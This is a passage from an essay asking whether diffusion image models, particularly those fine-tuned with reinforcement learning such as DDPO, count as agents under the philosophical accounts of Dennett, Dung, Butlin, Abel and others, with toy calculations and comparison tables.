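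Nearly every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, and only a tiny fraction look natural and match a prompt. Denoising usually reaches one of these pictures from any starting noise and corrects many small disturbances along the way. But it won't reliably return to one particular picture, and it can't repair serious damage done in the last few steps.

The denoising chain is therefore an optimizing system, within limits, but that system is the network, the sampler and the computer working together. An untuned diffusion model also qualifies, since it turns static into natural pictures. Fine-tuning only changes the target set, for example to pictures with high aesthetic scores. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl qualifies too. Flint's definition captures what is striking about denoising, but it defines optimization, and something can optimize in this sense without being an agent.

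### Predicting behavior from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us understand it, an approach he called the intentional stance. As Abel and colleagues explain, he contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we consider what a system is made of, and the design stance, in which we consider how it is designed to work.

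In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung contrasts a chess program with a pocket calculator. We can sometimes understand the chess program better by supposing that it is trying to capture our queen, but supposing that the calculator is trying to get its sums right adds nothing to our predictions, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state.

No one could predict a picture by working through billions of multiplications by hand, so almost any description is more useful for prediction than the physical one. It is fairer to compare the intentional stance with the design stance. From the design stance, an ordinary diffusion model estimates which clean images could have produced a noisy one, given the images it trained on.

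The design description often predicts the model's output better than a goal does. If the model were trying to draw whatever the prompt asks for, we would expect "Four roses" to produce flowers. The design description explains why it produces whiskey instead: Four Roses is a bourbon brand, so those words probably accompanied pictures of whiskey in the training data.

Attributing a goal to the model looks more useful after fine-tuning, but a description of its behavior can predict more. For one of Black and colleagues' models, "it is trying to make large files" and "it adds noise to its pictures" both correctly predict that the model will add noise to pictures of an animal it hasn't trained on. The second description also predicts that the frozen model will keep adding noise if the researchers begin to reward small files, while the first leaves this unclear.

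If someone blocked the noise, the two descriptions would lead to different predictions, because only the one that includes a goal would lead us to expect the model to find another way of making large files. Until there is evidence that the frozen model does this, Dennett's test gives us little reason to ascribe a goal to the denoiser.

### A score on five dimensions

Dung thinks that a single yes or no hides too much. In his account, a system can have more or less agency on five dimensions:

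- goal-directedness, which at its lowest level means returning to certain states in many situations and despite disturbances, so that ascribing a goal is useful
- autonomy, or starting to act without someone else's intervention, and relying on learning rather than built-in knowledge
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else carrying out the action
- planning, which requires a learned sensitivity to the later benefits of an action
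- intentionality, or acting for reasons that the system can reflect on

Minimal goal-directedness is the threshold for agency. A system without it has no agency on any of the other dimensions, because its autonomy or planning would have no goal to serve.

The denoiser is a borderline case at this threshold. Dung thinks the best way to predict a large language model before fine-tuning is to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately. By the same reasoning, we could ascribe to a denoiser the goal of predicting noise accurately. Unlike the calculator, it also pulls a disturbed picture back toward a natural-looking one. But it stops after a few seconds, so it doesn't maintain the result. On a generous reading, it could just meet the threshold.

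The diffusion model scores nothing for autonomy or efficacy. Dung points out that ChatGPT starts only when someone prompts it, and that a language model without tools only produces text for people to act on. Similarly, an image generator starts only when prompted and only produces pictures. The diffusion model also scores nothing for intentionality, since there is no evidence that it has beliefs, let alone reflects on them.

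Fine-tuning might matter for planning. Dung says reinforcement learning systems have the required sensitivity because they learn to take actions that are rewarded only later. If this is true of a model fine-tuned with DDPO, that model would score higher than the original on planning and the same on the other four dimensions. Under Dung's rule for comparing systems, it would then have more agency overall. He takes this view of planning from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, whose account gives the best case for calling the denoiser an agent.

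### Learning from what one's outputs lead to

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. He starts with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that learning is what turns behavior into action. Suppose a bird sees a red pellet, pecks at it and finds it tasty. The bird's visual system already has a state that occurs when it sees red pellets, and learning connects this state to pecking. Afterward, the bird pecks because that state indicates a red pellet, so Dretske counts the pecking as an action.

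Butlin objects that Dretske's theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that labels photographs, has an internal pattern of activity that correlates with pandas, and training connected this pattern to the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it only labels photographs and doesn't pursue anything.

Butlin says AlexNet lacks instrumental behavior, because its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. In a video game, each move changes the next screen, so a program that learns to play can learn to make a move that earns no points now but leads to a position where points are available.

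Butlin's account sets two conditions for agency. First, a system must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, this process must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs and that its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over episodes of interaction with an environment.

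DDPO seems to fit well. The network learns to respond differently to different noisy images. An episode consists of many denoising steps, each step's output becomes the next step's input, and the feedback depends on the final image.

Butlin doesn't require an agent to calculate where its outputs will lead, so the fact that DDPO's network never does this doesn't rule it out on his account. One of his examples is Monte Carlo control, a simple method in which a program plays whole episodes and records the average total reward that followed each action in each state. It then favors the actions with the highest averages. The program doesn't have to represent which state an action leads to, because later states influence its learning through the reward. Butlin counts this as enough for agency, and DDPO also learns from whole episodes and their final scores.

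The toy model with two denoising steps shows that DDPO's training signal for an early step depends on how that step affects later ones. The first step contributed 0.5 to the gradient because half of its output is carried into the final number. If the last step ignored its input, the first output would make no difference to the reward, and its average contribution to the gradient would be zero.

Butlin also thinks that a system is still an agent after engineers stop training it and use it with fixed weights, because whether an output is an action depends on the process that produced it. On this view, a network that learned through DDPO doesn't stop being an agent when its weights are frozen. Under the causal definition, by contrast, a frozen policy generally isn't an agent because it can't adapt.

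### Would an untuned diffusion model count?

Butlin's argument seems not to apply to an untuned diffusion model, even though that model also feeds each output back in as the next input. He rules out a very similar case, GPT-3, which adds each new word to its own input when it writes a paragraph. In its original training, GPT-3 predicted the next word of existing texts. Its predictions never affected its later inputs during that training, so it couldn't learn to exploit such effects.

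A diffusion model trained in the ordinary way isn't an agent by Butlin's standard, because the network processes its own partly denoised images only after training.

On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends partly on how it learned. He considers a network that learns by supervised training to copy everything a reinforcement learning agent does. He denies that the copy is an agent, because its learning process wasn't sensitive to the effects of its outputs. Likewise, if we trained a new denoiser to copy every output of a DDPO model, the two would make the same pictures from the same noise, but only the original could count as an agent.

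Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the account. Butlin can reply that why a system does something matters, as well as what it does. The DDPO model produces a given early output partly because similar outputs led to well-scored pictures, while the copy produces it because the DDPO model did.

### Is a half-finished picture an environment?

Butlin's second condition involves interaction with an environment, and here his argument for the denoiser becomes uncertain. He describes an environment as something that a system's outputs affect in ways that then affect its inputs. A half-finished image fits this description, because it sits in the computer's memory, the network's output changes it, and the network then receives it again as input. Nothing in the image blocks those changes the way a maze's walls block movement, but Butlin doesn't say that an environment has to resist.

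Butlin's discussion of translation software supports the opposite conclusion. Some translation programs use beam search, a method that starts with a few likely first words, extends each into several partial sentences, compares them and outputs the best complete sentence. The words chosen early affect what the program works on later, so this process also feeds its results back in. But Butlin says that beam search isn't enough for agency, because the program's outputs are whole sentences and it doesn't select them for their effects on future inputs.

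An image generator's half-finished pictures correspond to the partial sentences, and its output is the finished picture, which has no effect on the next prompt. If we describe the generator this way, DDPO is solving a bandit problem. Butlin says systems for bandit problems generally aren't agents, because the state of the environment doesn't change.

DDPO adjusts the network according to what its intermediate outputs led to, whereas beam search only uses a network that has finished training. Someone arguing that the denoiser is an agent could cite this difference, but it doesn't address Butlin's stated reason for excluding beam search, which is about what counts as the system's output.

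The answer depends on whether we take the system to be the network alone or the whole image generator. The network's output leaves it at every step and the sampler feeds it back in, while nothing leaves the whole generator until the picture is finished. Butlin ascribes goals to whole systems that interact with environments, which favors treating the whole generator as the system but doesn't settle the matter.

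The alternatives to DDPO give another reason to prefer the second choice. Suppose we fine-tune two copies of a model on the same reward, one with Flow-GRPO and the other with AWM, which treats only the finished picture as an action. If we take the system to be the network, the Flow-GRPO copy seems to be an agent, while the AWM copy seems to have solved a bandit problem. But Xue and colleagues' proof implies that, under ideal conditions, the two methods teach the network much the same thing on average.

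Butlin could accept that one copy of the model is an agent and the other isn't, as he does with an agent and a network that imitates it. But the imitating network never learned from the reward, while both copies here made pictures, received scores and changed because of them. The main difference between the copies was how noisy their updates were, so it is more natural to count both as agents or neither. If both count, treating the denoising steps as actions isn't what made them agents. If neither does, the steps are internal to the system, as they are in beam search.

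### Functions without goals

Even if the fine-tuned denoiser isn't an agent, Butlin's account can still explain why we are tempted to say it is trying to do something. He distinguishes goals from functions. A heart can succeed or fail at pumping blood without being an agent. Pumping is its function because hearts that pumped helped animals survive and reproduce. Learning can create functions too. When training preserves a feature of a network because it has a certain effect, producing that effect becomes the feature's function.

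In this sense, the habit of adding noise in the file-size experiment has the function of making files larger, because training strengthened the habit for that effect. The garbled captions on the turtle pictures have the function of getting LLaVA to report the right number. A caption too garbled for LLaVA to use has failed at its function, even if no agent was trying to write it. AlexNet's features have functions as well, so this sort of success and failure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

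Butlin also describes a more demanding kind of agency, which involves acting for reasons. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that search forward using a model of their environment can do this. One example is R-Max, a method he discusses in the earlier paper. The program keeps one table of the predicted result of each action and another of the expected reward in each state. Before acting, it calculates the consequences of different sequences of actions a fixed number of steps ahead, then begins the sequence with the highest total expected reward.

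A denoiser has something like a forecast, since each step includes an estimate of the finished picture. But R-Max also estimates where other actions would lead and how good each result would be. There is no evidence that a denoiser compares alternatives in this way, so even if it is a minimal agent, it doesn't act for reasons in Butlin's sense.

### Moving the boundary

Abel and colleagues argue that we should expect answers to depend on choices like this one, because we can say whether something is an agent only relative to a frame. A frame is a set of four commitments about where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting.

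The point about boundaries comes partly from *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019). Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program runs the same way in both cases, but the theory can give different results.

A version of Jiang's simplest example has two screens, A and B, which appear equally often. The only action earns 1 on screen A and 0 on screen B. The screens are identical once shrunk, so the program predicts 0.5 for both. If the shrinking is part of the environment, there is only one kind of screen, with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is correct. If the shrinking is part of the agent, there are two kinds of screen and the prediction is wrong for both. The actual average reward is 0.5 either way, but a standard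 theorem guarantees at least 0.5 under the first description and only −0.5 under the second.

Jiang lists quantities that depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment, including the value of a state and the best possible policy. But the average return of a fixed policy from the usual starting states doesn't depend on that boundary, so we can measure it by running the policy many times without deciding where the agent ends.

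With a diffusion model, we can move the boundary by moving the sampler's noise. DDPO puts the noise inside the policy, so the action is the next noisy picture. We could instead say that the network's prediction is the action and that the environment then adds noise to the result. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scores as Actions*, developed the theory for an arrangement of this kind. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Score as Action*, then used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. The "score" in the titles isn't a reward. It is a rescaled version of the network's noise prediction, and it points toward more probable images. In their formulation, the picture changes according to

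change in picture = fixed part + g² · (action) + fresh noise

where g depends only on the time. Since the fresh noise is no longer part of the action, they add a separate amount of randomness to the action itself so that training can try alternatives.

Jiang notes that we can go further and rewrite any reinforcement learning problem so that all its random numbers are drawn at the start and stored in the first state, which makes everything afterward deterministic. NCDPO, the method that removed the inner decision process from robot controllers, did this with the noise for each denoising chain.

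In the toy model, when θ = 0, x_1 = 0.8 and the last noise is −0.1, the last step's centre is 0.4 and the final number, which is also the reward, is 0.3.

| Where the noise belongs | Last action | Expected reward before the action | Expected reward after the action | Average reward over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the policy | 0.3, the final number | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| In the environment | 0.4, the centre | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
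| In the starting state | 0.4, the centre | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The action and the expected rewards depend on the boundary, but the final number and the average over all runs don't.

Counting the noise as part of the environment also makes the denoiser look more like an agent. The denoiser then outputs a picture and the environment alters it at random, much as the slippery floor interferes with the grid robot's moves. This weakens the objection that the denoiser has no environment, but the calculation is the same and only our description of it has changed.

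Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to set its own boundary. A bacterium keeps repairing its membrane in the same place even if an observer draws the boundary elsewhere. Nothing about a diffusion model determines whether the noise is inside or outside the boundary, so on their account, the ease of moving the boundary would count against the denoiser being an agent.

### Are some frames better than others?

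If the verdict depends on the frame, and the choice of frame is arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues argue, then any verdict might seem acceptable. Their argument is especially convincing for goals, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so.

The formula for the reward-tilted distribution allows us to do the same with any change to a diffusion model. Suppose that a model makes three images with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A damaged file then changes the weights, and the probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let the reward for each image be the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one:

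log(0.5/0.7) = −0.34

log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41

log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69

With these rewards and a KL penalty of strength 1, the damaged model is exactly what ideal fine-tuning would produce. We could therefore say that it pursues these rewards perfectly, although the damage was accidental. The description fits because we derived the rewards from its behavior, so it doesn't help us predict anything new.

We can choose between frames by preferring those that predict or explain more, as Abel and colleagues mention. Dung makes the related point that goal-directedness consists of objective patterns in behavior, even if we notice them only when we look for goals.

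If we describe a frozen denoiser as an agent that seeks reward, we will wrongly expect its pictures to change when the reward does. We avoid this mistake by describing it as a function that estimates noise. But if training continues, it helps to ascribe the goal to the whole training process, because we can then predict that the pictures will change with the reward.

For the furniture robot, it is useful to treat the controller as the agent and the objects it handles as the environment. If we suppose that the robot is trying to get the peg into the hole, we can expect it to adjust a crooked peg. Treating its individual denoising steps as an agent's choices doesn't help us predict this.

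A frame can also be useful for reasons unrelated to agency. Zhao and colleagues wanted a formulation that didn't tie training to a fixed number of steps. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with DDPO on one prompt, using 50 steps per image, the average ImageReward score rose by 0.046 for images made in 50 steps but by less than 0.016 for images made in 100. That is a practical reason to treat the network's prediction as the action, but neither it nor DDPO's success at computing gradients gives us more reason to think that the network has a goal.

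Whether the model counts as an agent depends on how it is described, but some answers are better than others. Treating each denoising step as an agent's choice has been useful for training, but it hasn't yet led to any predictions about a frozen model that a simpler description wouldn't also give.

| Account | Is the frozen, fine-tuned denoiser an agent? | What decides it | Is the verdict different for an untuned model? |
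|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | It doesn't maintain itself or have norms of its own | No |
| Flint | The chain is an optimizing system, which needn't be an agent | It reliably turns noise into natural pictures | No |
| Dennett | Not on present evidence | A goal doesn't yet improve on a description of how it works | No |
| Dung | Minimally, at most | Borderline goal-directedness, with no autonomy or efficacy | Possibly, on planning |
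| Butlin | Yes if the system is the network, probably not if it is the whole generator | Whether half-finished pictures count as outputs to an environment | Yes, an untuned model isn't an agent in either case |
| Abel and colleagues | It depends on the frame | The choice of boundary, causal variables, goals and adaptation | It depends on the frame |
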